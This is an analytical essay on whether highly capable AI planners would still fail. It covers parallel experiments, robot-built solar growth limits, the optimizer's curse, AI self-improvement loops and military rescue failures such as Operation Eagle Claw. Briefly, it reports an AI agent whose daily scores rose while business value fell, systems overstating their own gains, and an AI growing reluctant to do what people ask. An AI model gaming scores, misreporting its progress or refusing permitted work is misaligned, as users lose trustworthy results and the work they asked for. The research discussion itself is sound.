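If some facts can be learned only by experiment, greater intelligence could still help by making experiments faster. Another reply to Heninger and Johnson describes an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each thinking at 100 times human speed, and has trillions of remote-controlled robot bodies. It would be far ahead of humanity, though not omniscient. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the more modest argument that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

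Running many experiments at once saves time. Suppose each of a large set of designs has a 1% chance of working and takes a month to test. A planner who tries them one at a time should expect to run about 100 tests, which would take more than eight years. A planner who tests 300 together has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works by the end of the first month. This requires 300 test rigs, and the designs must fail independently. If all 300 rely on the same wrong figure for the strength of a material, they will all fail, and the planner will need a second round.

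JS Denain and Anson Ho examine the argument from numbers in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). They quote the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, a year or two after it begins inventing. Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that AIs would improve very fast once they did all AI research. But they point out that the timeline also depends on how hard the technologies are to develop, which hardly anyone has worked out.

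They propose to estimate this one technology at a time. A researcher would first define the technology concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local material and launches them onward. The researcher would then fix the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can operate, estimate how much time or what resources the AIs would need, and vary the assumptions to see what changes. This doesn't require predicting how a superintelligence thinks, because if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build the probe in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't build it, smarter ones still might, but the result would at least show what the disagreement depends on.

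As evidence that such studies can work, Denain and Ho cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. They admit to choosing successful examples. This kind of study can also show that a goal is achievable while leaving out the failures involved in reaching it. Many rockets exploded as engineers worked to achieve what Tsiolkovsky had shown was possible.

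### Solar power built by robots

Denain and Ho could think of only one public study close to their proposal, by Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), Binder asks how fast an energy system could reproduce itself if robots supplied all the labour and engineers had made decades of further advances. The central quantity is energy payback time, the time a system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than one tenth per day, compounded continuously, even if nothing else limits its growth.

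Today's large solar installations need about a year. Binder cuts this to about ten days by making everything light and short-lived. The panels are thin plastic films containing two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Robots unroll them and staple them to the ground, and they need to last one year instead of 25. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and a line carries the electricity 1,000 kilometres.

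The factories take energy to build as well, and they weigh more heavily the faster the system grows, because young factories have not yet spread their own cost over many products. If g is the daily growth rate, Binder's limit is the solution of

g(T + gC) = 1,

where T is the payback time for the grid itself, 10.4 days, and C stands for the factories, at 154 days squared. This gives a growth rate of about 5.4% a day.

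| What the estimate for the 1,000-kilometre design includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the grid | 7 days |
| The same, plus energy to build the factories | 13 days |
| The same, plus time for processing materials and building factories | 16 days |
| Grid and factories, with as much capital as today's industry uses, without delays | 32 days |

With delays included, Binder's shortest doubling times range from 9 to 23 days across four versions of the design, with and without storage and long-distance lines. These are limits that energy sets on growth, not forecasts. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously and thinks that chips, robots and vehicles, which need longer supply chains, could limit the economy's growth more than energy does.

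Binder's equation also shows which physical failures would matter. If every part of the grid stopped working after 30 days instead of a year, the doubling time would rise only from 13 days to about 16, because most of the grid at any moment would be new. If the parts lasted less than ten days, they would produce less energy than it took to make them, and the grid could not grow. Scattered breakdowns would therefore slow growth only slightly, but a flaw common to every unit could stop it. The main concern is a battery catalyst that must last a year but has been demonstrated for only hundreds of hours. Binder's alternative is to use simpler catalysts, which would lower the share of stored energy that the batteries return only from about 55% to 50%.

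The estimate also assumes the robots are already in place. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate growth without any new technology. If robots and computers did all the work, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Vasco Grilo shared an interview with Binder, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum and commented that these analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. Even on Binder's assumptions, growth would be slow at first. Today's factories have few robots and a shortage of the machine tools to make more, so electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

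## The view that surprises move to new territory as ability grows

Some writers expect surprises to continue however able planners become, because planners will attempt harder things. For example, an energy system that doubled every few weeks would be unlike anything engineers have run before, and its builders would learn things about plastic panels and cheap batteries that no one has recorded.

### The incompetence gap

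The LessWrong user juggins argued for this view in a January 2025 post, *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*. juggins distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do things. Facts reduce the number of failures a learner needs, but skill comes from acting, failing and adjusting. Skill gained on one task carries over to similar tasks only up to a point, and there is always a harder task beyond it. juggins calls the distance between what an agent attempts and what it can do reliably its incompetence gap.

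When a reader took the argument as a reason to think AI less dangerous, juggins replied that a superintelligence could still defeat people on purpose and might also kill them by accident while trying out very advanced physics.

A formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) helps to put numbers on the gap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a person would need for it. If a system completes half of all tasks of length h, and β describes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer, then the task length at which it succeeds with probability p is

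h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 1. The system succeeds at half of its 16-hour tasks, but it is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. If its users give it 16-hour tasks anyway, the incompetence gap runs from about ten minutes to 16 hours. Suppose a better system has an h of 64 hours. It completes 80% of the 16-hour tasks, but if its users move on to 64-hour tasks, it fails at half of them, the same rate as the old system on 16-hour tasks.

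*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released over two years. It scored how consistently each model behaved when repeating a task, how well it coped with faults and reworded instructions, and how well it could tell when it was likely to be wrong. These scores improved much less than the share of tasks the models completed. But the scoring deliberately leaves out raw success. One component is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that improves from 20% to 80% scores 0.36 both times, although it now fails only a quarter as often. The study therefore shows that an able system can still be erratic, but not that failures are as common as before.

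### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

There is also a statistical reason to expect surprises, which doesn't depend on how anyone acquires skill. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option probably ranked first partly because its value was overestimated. The decision maker should therefore expect it to be worth less than its estimate.

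Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the chosen plan with the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high, because otherwise the planner would have chosen the other one, and its true value is at most as high. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best plan's, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased.

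The size of the effect depends on how many plans the planner compares. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The winner's average overestimate is then s times the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate that value as

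(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

This gives about 1.5s for ten plans, 2.5s for a hundred and 4.9s for a million. If a planner halves its error but searches a million plans instead of ten, the disappointment therefore rises from about 1.5 to 2.4 times the old error.

That example is extreme, because when all plans are equally good, a wider search can't find a better one. Smith and Winkler call it "the worst possible case". They also tried three plans whose true values differ by equal steps. The average disappointment is 0.85s when the plans are equal, 0.54s when they are one s apart and 0.07s when they are three apart. These figures come from their 2007 *Correction*, which replaced figures that a simulation error had made too low. As the gap widens, the chance of picking the best plan rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%.

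If there are good plans to find, the more capable planner does much better. Suppose the plans' true values also follow a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| | Ten plans, error 1 | A million plans, error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the chosen plan, on average | 2.18 | 5.44 |
| Its true value, on average | 1.09 | 4.35 |
| Disappointment | 1.09 | 1.09 |

Both planners are equally disappointed, but the second gets four times as much. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the planner too optimistic about the plan's value, but doesn't mean the choice was bad. For physical plans, though, excess optimism can itself cause harm. Someone who overestimates a bridge's strength may send too heavy a lorry across it.

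Plans may also share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil field, where every development plan may rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, all the plans look better than they are, but none gains an advantage over the others. Shared errors therefore weaken the optimizer's curse, but they can still ruin the project, since switching to the second-best plan won't help. A planner entering a new operating regime with an untested theory also faces this danger, which the optimizer's curse doesn't describe.

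An incomplete measure of success can also lead to disappointment. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports on an AI agent that was trained to order onions for a store, with each morning's order scored separately. Its scores rose, but the value of the business over 90 days fell. The daily score left out the suppliers' minimum orders, which tied the onions to other goods on the same truck, and the money and storage that all the goods shared. In early versions, the storage dock turned away up to 306 cases in a quarter. Robot policies that exploit a simulator's errors fail in a similar way. Better estimates of the daily score would not have helped the onion agent, because the score itself was wrong.

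### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a high estimate with some scepticism before choosing. The planner starts with a prior, meaning a belief about how good plans of this kind usually are, and moves each estimate toward it. If such plans have an average value m and vary around it with standard deviation σ, and the estimates err with standard deviation s, the corrected value is

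m + [σ²/(σ² + s²)] × (estimate − m).

For the planner with a million plans, the factor in square brackets is 0.8, which lowers an estimate of 5.44 to 4.35. The planner gets 4.35 on average, so the disappointment disappears.

The correction can also change which plan looks best. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites Denrell and Liu (2012), who showed that the most impressive option can predictably be the wrong one if some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimated value of 3 with an error of 0.5, and an untried plan has an estimated value of 4 with an error of 2. If m is 0 and σ is 1, the corrected values are 2.4 for the familiar plan and 0.8 for the untried one.

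But the planner has to know σ and s. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler stating this condition, and Ben-Haim objects that the necessary probabilities may not be available. These probabilities are easiest to get for work that people have done many times. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), for example, describes a method that pools many experiments to judge how far to adjust each result. In new territory there may be nothing to pool. The choice then depends on how much untried plans vary in true value, which nobody has measured. If they vary three times as much as familiar ones, the untried plan's corrected value is about 2.8 instead of 0.8, so the planner chooses it.

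A planner can also misjudge the size of its own error. Suppose the planner with a million plans believes its error is still 0.5, but the error in the new regime is 1. After correction, it expects 5.5 from its chosen plan and gets 3.4. The correction has removed only about two fifths of the disappointment.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured these effects in AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. Each system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions, and the researchers then checked the result on 600 questions not used in the choice. The final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the small set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

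Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse, and apparent gains were less reliable once the easy improvements had been made. Hu and Tang also ran GEPA, a tool that searches for better instructions, on a task that involved sorting questions by type. Starting from simple instructions and using 16 test questions, GEPA overstated its gain by 26.5 points, but the real gain was still 18.5. When they restarted it from its own best result, it reported a gain of 25 points, but the real gain was 1.6. This fits the idea that illusions make up more of a system's apparent progress as it nears the limit of what it can do. But the runs from the simple start also support Gelman's point. With 256 test questions, GEPA no longer overstated its gain, and the real gain was about the same, at 19 points.

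Hu and Tang then used a prior from separate pilot runs to predict how much the improvement from the first accepted rewrite would be overstated. With 16 questions, the average prediction was 9.0 points and the average overstatement was 9.1. The prediction could be far off for a single combination of model and task. In one, it was 5.9 points and the actual overstatement was 1.9. In another, it was 7.0 and the actual overstatement was 12.9, though each combination had only a handful of cases. An acceptance rule based on the prior did no better over whole runs than keeping every apparent improvement.

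Scoring the first and the latest instructions on 64 unused questions worked better, cutting the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took only 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what the search had used. A planner working on an unfamiliar kind of reactor could also run a fresh test, but it would have to build something to test.

### How much depends on ambition

A planner doesn't have to leave the regimes it knows. CERN avoided trouble by running the LHC at half energy, and an AI system could likewise turn down tasks beyond its reliable range. Rabanser and colleagues note that a less capable system can be highly reliable within such limits. juggins expects that an AI aware of how badly it might fail could become reluctant to do some of what people ask. The view therefore holds only if planners will keep attempting tasks they can't do reliably.

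Ben-Haim's alternative to a prior shows how a need for better results can push a planner into new territory. He asks how large an error a plan could suffer and still deliver the result the planner requires. Suppose the familiar plan has an estimated value of 3 and a usual error of 0.5, while the untried plan has an estimated value of 4 and a usual error of 2. If the planner needs a value of at least 1.5, the familiar plan can absorb an error three times its usual size, and the untried plan only 1.25 times. If the planner needs 2.9, the familiar plan can absorb only 0.2 times its usual error and the untried plan 0.55 times, so the untried plan becomes the safer choice. A company whose rival has just raised the standard, or an army that is losing, may be in this position. Both plans are then likely to fall short, so an increase in failures would reflect the higher requirement rather than poorer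 planning.

Too much caution also hurts results. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a simulated laboratory and 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. Three models used 75% to 94% of their measurements to retest candidates. They chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but had measured too few to find the best ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% of its measurements on repeats and explored more widely, but often chose a candidate that had looked good in a single reading. On an artificial set of candidates, all five models did worse than a simple fixed rule that used about a quarter of its measurements on repeats. The three cautious models retested less when given a list of untried candidates, so their caution came partly from a lack of new candidates to try.

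Competitive pressure makes the premise about ambition plausible for AI. juggins expects AI companies to release their systems and customers to use them widely, and expects the systems to do impressive work but also "screw a lot of things up". But a planner can be dangerous without being very ambitious. One reader of juggins's essay suggested that an AI might need to solve only problems that a person could solve with a thousand years to think and a hundred simultaneous first attempts, if just one had to succeed. juggins largely accepts this, and thinks that wiping out humanity would soon be well within a superintelligence's abilities.

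Another reader expected mistakes to almost vanish at extreme levels of intelligence, because such a mind could simulate the world from the bottom up, using atoms to model molecules and molecules to model cells. Since all atoms of one kind obey the same few rules, a simulation with millions of parts might need very little data. This is a good reason to expect better predictions for materials and molecules that nobody has made yet, but a weaker one for particular machines, whose parts may share a design but differ in practice, as the joints of the LHC did. The reader made an exception for minds smarter than the one running the simulation, since simulating them would mean building them.

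### What would count against the view

Failures can move to harder tasks and become rarer at the same time. Suppose a system that once completed 16-hour tasks half the time now completes 64-hour tasks half the time. If its users have moved only from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks, its failure rate falls from a half to a third, and all the remaining failures are on tasks longer than before. The weakest version of the view, that some task will always be too hard, is probably true but is little help in predicting how often plans will fail. A stronger version is that failures at the edge of a planner's experience stay about as common as ability grows.

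The stronger version can be tested if someone decides beforehand what counts as new territory. Otherwise its defenders can call territory new whenever a plan fails there and familiar whenever it succeeds. For a bridge, the measure might be how far its span exceeds the previous longest of its type, and for a rocket or an aircraft it might be size or speed. If later designers took equally large steps beyond what others had tried, but their first attempts failed less often and less badly, that would be evidence against the view. If they took smaller steps, fewer failures would show only that designers had become more careful.

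## Operation Eagle Claw: which failures could have been foreseen

On 4 November 1979, Iranian militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The American military spent more than five months planning a rescue, codenamed Operation Eagle Claw, and launched it on the evening of 24 April 1980. It ended that night in the Iranian desert, before the rescuers reached Tehran, because too many of their helicopters had dropped out for ordinary reasons: a warning light, a dust cloud and a cracked hydraulic fitting.

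The case helps us judge what a better planner could have done, because six senior officers later examined what each part of the force had known and what difference that knowledge might have made. Their findings appeared as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report after the retired admiral who led the review. The Joint Chiefs, who head the American armed services, had approved the rescue plan, but none of the six reviewers had taken part in it.

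### Eight helicopters, then five

The plan needed two nights. On the first, eight RH-53D helicopters, a navy type used for minesweeping, would fly low and in darkness for nearly 600 nautical miles, from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to a desert refuelling site called Desert One. C-130 transport aircraft would bring the fuel and the assault force, and the helicopters would then carry the soldiers to a hiding place near Tehran before dawn. On the second night the soldiers would drive into the city and storm the embassy, and the helicopters would take everyone to an airfield where larger aircraft would be waiting. The planners had decided that the mission needed at least six working helicopters to continue from Desert One.

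About two hours after takeoff, the crew of helicopter 6 saw a warning of possible rotor-blade failure. They landed and abandoned the machine, and another helicopter picked them up. An hour later the formation flew through a cloud of suspended dust and then into a larger, denser one, where helicopter 5 lost several flight and navigation instruments and turned back to the carrier. The other six reached Desert One between 50 and 85 minutes late. Helicopter 2 arrived with a failed hydraulic pump, so only five were fit to continue. The commander called off the mission, and President Carter agreed.

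As the force prepared to leave, one helicopter struck a C-130 while moving aside to let another refuel. Eight men died in the fire and five were injured. The survivors flew out in the remaining C-130s and left the helicopters behind.

If any one of the three lost helicopters had been fit to fly on, the force would have had its six.

### The rotor-blade warning

The main beam inside each RH-53D rotor blade holds nitrogen under pressure. A fall in pressure sets off a warning because it can mean the beam is cracked, but a leaky valve or a poor seal can also cause it. The crew of helicopter 6 landed, confirmed the warning on the indicator at the blade, and stopped flying, which was the normal procedure.

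The Holloway report states that the navy's repair depot had received 210 blades of this type, 43 of them because of a pressure warning, and had found no cracks. The RH-53D fleet had flown 38,216 hours by the end of 1979 without a cracked blade. Related helicopters had suffered 31 cracks and three crashes, so there was a reason for the procedure. But the manufacturer had calculated in 1974 that a cracked blade would last about 27 hours at 120 knots. Based on those figures, the Air Force allowed its own crews to fly at up to 130 knots for up to five hours after a warning.

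The helicopters were flying at about 120 knots, so helicopter 6 was roughly three hours from Desert One and could have reached it within the Air Force limit. The later flights, to the hiding place and out of Tehran, would probably have taken it past five hours, but not past the manufacturer's estimate. The risk of a crack was also small. If more than 7% of these warnings had meant a crack, there would have been less than a 5% chance of getting 43 harmless ones in a row.

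The pilots didn't know this. Radvanyi (2002), in *Operation Eagle Claw*, explains that they were marines used to an older version of the system, in which the warning meant landing at once, and nobody had told them the navy's version was different. The same warning had already stopped a helicopter during training, but nobody followed it up. Valliere (1992), in *Disaster at Desert One*, quotes Edward Seiffert, who led the helicopter pilots, as saying that with this knowledge he might have changed the rule for aborting, or asked his superiors to change it. General James Vaught, who commanded the whole operation, concluded that the rule should have required another sign of trouble, such as vibration.

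Better planning could have prevented this loss more easily than the other two. The facts were in American maintenance records, and training had shown which records to check. A planner only had to ask what might stop a helicopter on the way and then find out how dangerous each fault was, which didn't require building anything or flying over Iran. The reviewers thought the staff of an established assault squadron might have done this, but the task force had put its helicopter unit together just for the mission.

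### The pilot who turned back

Unlike the dust the crews had met while training in the American West, the fine dust of the Iranian desert can hang in the air for hours after the wind has dropped, often a hundred miles from the storm that raised it. The task force's weather team knew this. By December 1979, the task force had a 1970 intelligence survey with a table showing how often suspended dust occurred in each place and month, and the table went into the weather section of the written plans.

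The helicopter pilots never heard about the dust. To keep the mission secret, the task force had separated its forecasters from its pilots, and an intelligence officer carried weather information from one group to the other. The pilots therefore couldn't question the forecasters, and the forecasters didn't learn what the pilots needed to know. Valliere writes that the C-130 crews knew of the dust, but according to the Holloway report they did not.

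The table would have prepared the pilots for dust, but they could not have learned from it whether there would be any on 24 April. The forecast for that night missed the dust. Satellite pictures were of limited use in the dark and did not show what lay close to the ground, and few people lived along the route to report conditions. Somebody had to fly the route to find out. A C-130 flying ahead of the helicopters would have met the dust perhaps an hour before they did. The reviewers pointed out that this would have needed no extra aircraft, fuel or crew, since C-130s were crossing the coast in the same area anyway. The planners had decided against it because one more aircraft over the route might alert people on the ground, and because they trusted the forecasters to predict clear weather.

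An early sighting might not have saved the mission that night, but the reviewers conjectured that it might have led Vaught to call the helicopters back and try again later. He would have had little time, because the nights were getting shorter and by 10 May the heat would reduce what each helicopter could lift, so the force would need more of them.

Better information could have kept helicopter 5 on the mission. When its pilot turned back about four hours into the flight, he was 25 minutes from the edge of the dust and 55 minutes from Desert One, where the air was clear. He later told the reviewers that he would probably have continued if he had known this. The crew of the leading C-130 knew, but the information never reached him. Valliere blames the order for almost complete radio silence. According to Radvanyi, the C-130 crews tried to warn the helicopters but could not make contact. If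 so, the communications were also at fault. The reviewers believed that the Nimitz could have relayed the information by secure transmission with little risk of revealing the mission.

The planners could also have made the mission less dependent on the weather by having C-130s fly ahead of the helicopters and guide them to Desert One. The helicopters had no navigators, and their crews had little confidence in their new navigation equipment. They found their way mainly by tracking speed, time and direction, and by looking at the ground through night-vision goggles. American C-130s had guided helicopters in the 1970 raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam. The reviewers concluded that guides would most likely have brought helicopter 5 to Desert One. Like the trader's lorry in the earlier example, a guide would have been useful whether or not anyone could predict the weather.

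### The hydraulic pump

On helicopter 2, a nut in the hydraulic system cracked, the fluid leaked out, and a pump failed. The crew flew on, hoping to make repairs at Desert One, but there was no spare pump there. The Holloway report defends the decision not to bring one. This kind of failure usually spreads bits of metal through the whole system, so mechanics would have had to flush it and replace the filters as well as fit the pump and mend the leak. They could not have done this in time for the helicopter to reach the hiding place before daylight.

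James Kyle, the officer in charge at Desert One, later questioned whether helicopter 2 had to drop out, but the reviewers judged it unsafe to fly. They mention no earlier sign of the cracked nut, so this failure resembles the bad joint in the LHC before anyone had passed a current through it. A very thorough inspection might have found the crack, but a planner would not have known to look for it in that nut on that helicopter. More careful maintenance would make such faults rarer, but the mission still needed more helicopters to survive the ones that remained.

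### How many helicopters to send

The planned number of helicopters rose from four to six, then seven, then eight, as the assault force grew and warmer weather reduced the load each helicopter could carry. The planners checked whether eight was enough using 18 months of reliability records for the whole RH-53D fleet, and the result seemed acceptable. The reviewers disagreed, though they admitted they had the benefit of hindsight. They estimated that a planner without other constraints would have asked for at least ten helicopters under the task force's combat rules, eleven in the most likely case, and up to twelve based on peacetime records. The Nimitz had room for a few more, and the force would have had enough fuel at Desert One for at least ten if it used some of its reserve.

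A standard formula shows how much the extra machines could add. Suppose n helicopters take off and each has a probability p of arriving fit to continue, independently of the others. The chance that at least six arrive fit is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 6 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k helicopters arrive fit.

| Helicopters launched | Each 62.5% reliable | Each 75% reliable | Each 80% reliable |
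|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37% | 68% | 80% |
| 9 | 55% | 83% | 91% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% | 97% |
| 11 | 81% | 97% | 99% |
| 12 | 88% | 99% | Over 99% |

The first column of results uses the proportion of helicopters that arrived fit on the night, five out of eight, which is a poor estimate of reliability because it rests on a single flight. The middle column matches the figures in NATO's *Applied Probability and Simulation to Understand Risk in Operation Eagle Claw* (2012), a set of draft slides for military analysts. Even if each helicopter had been 80% reliable, sending eight would have left a one in five chance of having too few. For a 95% chance of having enough, each would have had to be about 89% reliable.

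Sam Savage, who promotes the use of probability in military planning, believes that the planners made an elementary mistake. He says they knew the helicopters were 75% reliable, calculated that 75% of eight is six, and sent eight, although that left nearly a one in three chance that fewer than six would work. His account is a good warning against planning on averages, but it doesn't fit the Holloway report well. The planners had done a risk analysis, and the published version of the report doesn't contain the 75% figure. They may have used the right formula but overestimated the helicopters' reliability.

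The result also depends on whether the mission needed six helicopters, which Valliere records as disputed. Charles Pitman, a Marine officer who had helped to prepare the helicopter force, said in 1991 that the assault force had practised a version with five, leaving behind some drivers, gunners and others. Kyle wrote that Seiffert and Charlie Beckwith, the commander of the assault force, swore they had never heard of it. At 75% reliability, needing only five of the eight helicopters would have raised the chance of having enough from 68% to 89%. Adding a ninth helicopter while still needing six would have raised it only to 83%. If Pitman is right, the five helicopters at Desert One were enough to continue, and President Carter agreed to call off the mission without hearing of that option.

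### What the dust does to the calculation

All the figures in the table are based on the assumption that the helicopters fail independently. This is reasonable for many mechanical faults, since a cracked nut on one helicopter has little to do with a leaky valve on another. It is less reasonable for the dust, because every helicopter had to fly through it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is dust on one night in four, and that each helicopter has a 90% chance of arriving fit on clear nights but only 30% on dusty ones. The average is still 75%, but the chance that at least six out of eight arrive fit is now about 72%. Launching twelve raises it only to 78%, compared with 99% in the table, because eight are nearly always enough on clear nights and even twelve usually aren't on dusty ones. A guide aircraft that helped every helicopter through the dust would help more than four extra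 helicopters.

The real dust made only one of the seven helicopters still flying turn back, fewer than in this example. But it also delayed the other six, and it would have delayed a larger force too. The first night's flying needed eight hours of darkness, and the planners wanted another hour in reserve. By 1 May the night would last only nine hours and 16 minutes, and the night of 24 April was only slightly longer. A delay of up to 85 minutes therefore used up most or all of the spare time.

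The Holloway report warns that the mission might have failed even with six working helicopters, because they would have left Desert One late. The reviewers thought this could have led to "a more serious situation" than the one that occurred. The helicopters might still have been in the air, or unloading soldiers near Tehran, at sunrise. The dust may not have been the only cause of the delay. Radvanyi writes that the flight plan contained a timing error, which meant the helicopters would have begun to arrive nearly an hour after the C-130s instead of 20 minutes. A better planner could have corrected this error before takeoff, but adding three helicopters would not have made up the lost time.

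### Poor planning or thin margins

Some who studied the operation concluded that better planning would have avoided most of this. In *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, Odom, a military officer, gave the White House a blunter judgement than the reviewers had published. He called the lack of guide aircraft "wholly inexcusable". He also thought that removing any one of several other weaknesses, such as the silence between aircraft, the poor navigation aids or the lack of a reconnaissance flight, would have kept the dust from causing at least one of the losses. He believed that no truly competent air staff had examined the number of helicopters.

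The way the task force worked made such mistakes hard to catch. Its planners largely reviewed their own plan. The Joint Chiefs heard three briefings on it, but no independent group had looked for its faults beforehand. As far as the reviewers could tell, nobody ever wrote out the final plan in full. Valliere mentions a three-man group that Vaught set up to criticise the plan, but its members came from inside the task force.

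The force also never held a full rehearsal. It tested the desert refuelling with two C-130s and four helicopters. On the night of the mission, the engines of four C-130s and six helicopters made it hard to talk or use a radio, and some pilots did not know who was giving them orders. According to Radvanyi, nobody had practised withdrawing from Desert One, which the force was doing when the collision happened. The reviewers thought a full rehearsal could have exposed some of the confusion, though they did not claim that clearer command at Desert One would have changed the outcome.

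The task force made most of these choices to keep the rescue secret, because captors who learned of it could move the hostages or kill them. More aircraft over Iran, more people who knew the plan and more radio messages all increased that danger. Time's *Debacle in The Desert* reports that the Pentagon made this argument against sending more than eight helicopters, and that Shimon Peres, Israel's defence minister during the successful hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976, agreed. The task force kept the mission secret until its aircraft had left Iran, so Holloway's group was reluctant to call the precautions too strict.

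The table can be used to estimate how much risk of discovery would have made another helicopter not worth sending. At 75% reliability, a ninth helicopter raises the chance of having at least six from 68% to 83%. If discovery is no worse than turning back, the ninth is worth sending unless it adds about a 19% risk of discovery. If discovery is as bad as a successful rescue is good, the limit drops to between 8% and 9%. With eight helicopters already making the same journey, even 8% seems a lot for one more. If each additional helicopter carried a 5% risk, and discovery were no worse than turning back, the best number to send would be ten.

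The argument from secrecy is even weaker for the rotor blades, because telling the pilots about the navy's repair records would have revealed nothing to Iran. It is also weak for the dust table, since the pilots already knew far more sensitive things about the mission. Secrecy is a stronger argument against the reconnaissance flight and the full rehearsal, which people outside the task force might have noticed. The reviewers believed that the force could have adopted most of their suggestions without endangering the secret if somebody had worked out in detail what each group needed to know. The task force instead tended to tell people as little as possible, which is a simpler rule to follow but depends on the person withholding a fact knowing who will need it.

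Hindsight makes the plan look worse than it did at the time. The reviewers knew which of the hazards in the weather section had mattered and which warning light had come on. Before the operation, Odom had encouraged the White House to have confidence in it, and he later accepted part of the blame. A planner in March 1980 would have had to examine many possible failures, most of which never happened. But it did not take unusual foresight to anticipate the blade warning, which had already come up in training, or dust on the route, which was in the task force's own tables.

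The reviewers unanimously concluded that the operation had been feasible, and that even all their suggested changes together could not have guaranteed success. Careful planning could have made it much more likely that six helicopters would leave Desert One on time. After that, the rescuers would still have had to hide for a day near Tehran, storm the embassy and fly the hostages out while the Iranians reacted. The reviewers thought it virtually impossible to measure the chances of that part succeeding.

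## Other military operations upset by equipment, terrain and weather

Operation Eagle Claw ended when the force lost one more helicopter than its plan allowed for. Two later American operations, in 2011 and 2026, also lost aircraft deep inside another country, but both succeeded.

### The walls at Abbottabad

On the night of 1 May 2011, two modified Black Hawk helicopters carried 23 Navy SEALs, an interpreter and a dog from Afghanistan to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA suspected Osama bin Laden was living. As the SEALs arrived, one helicopter went out of control. Its tail hit the compound wall, and the pilot made a soft crash landing.

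The SEALs had rehearsed on mock-ups in North Carolina and in the Nevada desert, where the elevation and the ground resembled those at the target. But the builders, in a hurry, had put up chain-link fences in place of the thick walls. Napier, in *OPERATION Neptune Spear*, blames the crash on this difference, because the walls created air conditions that the crew had not met in training. The rehearsal had a reality gap, as computer simulations can.

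A hovering helicopter stays up by pushing air down. Over open ground this air spreads out sideways, and a fence lets most of it through. A solid wall turns it upward, and some of it can pass down through the rotor again. The blades then produce less lift because the air they meet is already moving downward. A helicopter that sinks into its own downwash can enter a vortex ring state, in which air circulates around the edge of the rotor and the helicopter keeps sinking. The pilot can escape by tilting the nose down and flying into undisturbed air, but a helicopter just above a courtyard has little height in which to do this.

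Weight makes the problem worse. In the simplest theory of hovering, the power needed is

P = √(T³ / 2ρA),

where T is the thrust (equal to the weight), ρ is the density of the air and A is the area the rotor sweeps. A helicopter that is 10% heavier needs about 15% more power, and air that is 10% thinner adds about 5%. AVweb's *Bin Laden Raid* points out that the equipment that hid the Black Hawk from radar probably made it heavier than the standard model.

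AVweb calls this explanation speculation and mentions another. A former special operations pilot said anti-radar coatings on the windscreen may make it hard to see out with night-vision equipment, so the helicopter's pilot may have clipped the wall with the tail rotor and then lost control. In that case, solid walls in Nevada might have made no difference, since a pilot can misjudge the distance to a fence too.

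If trapped air was the cause, the planners had every essential fact. They had studied the compound for months and knew it had walls, and experienced helicopter pilots know how walls affect airflow. Someone only had to go through the differences between the mock-up and the compound and ask which of them affected flight. An AVweb article questions whether the pilots' briefing covered the walls at all, because Admiral Mike Mullen, who watched the training, seemed to indicate that the teams did not learn the target until shortly before they left.

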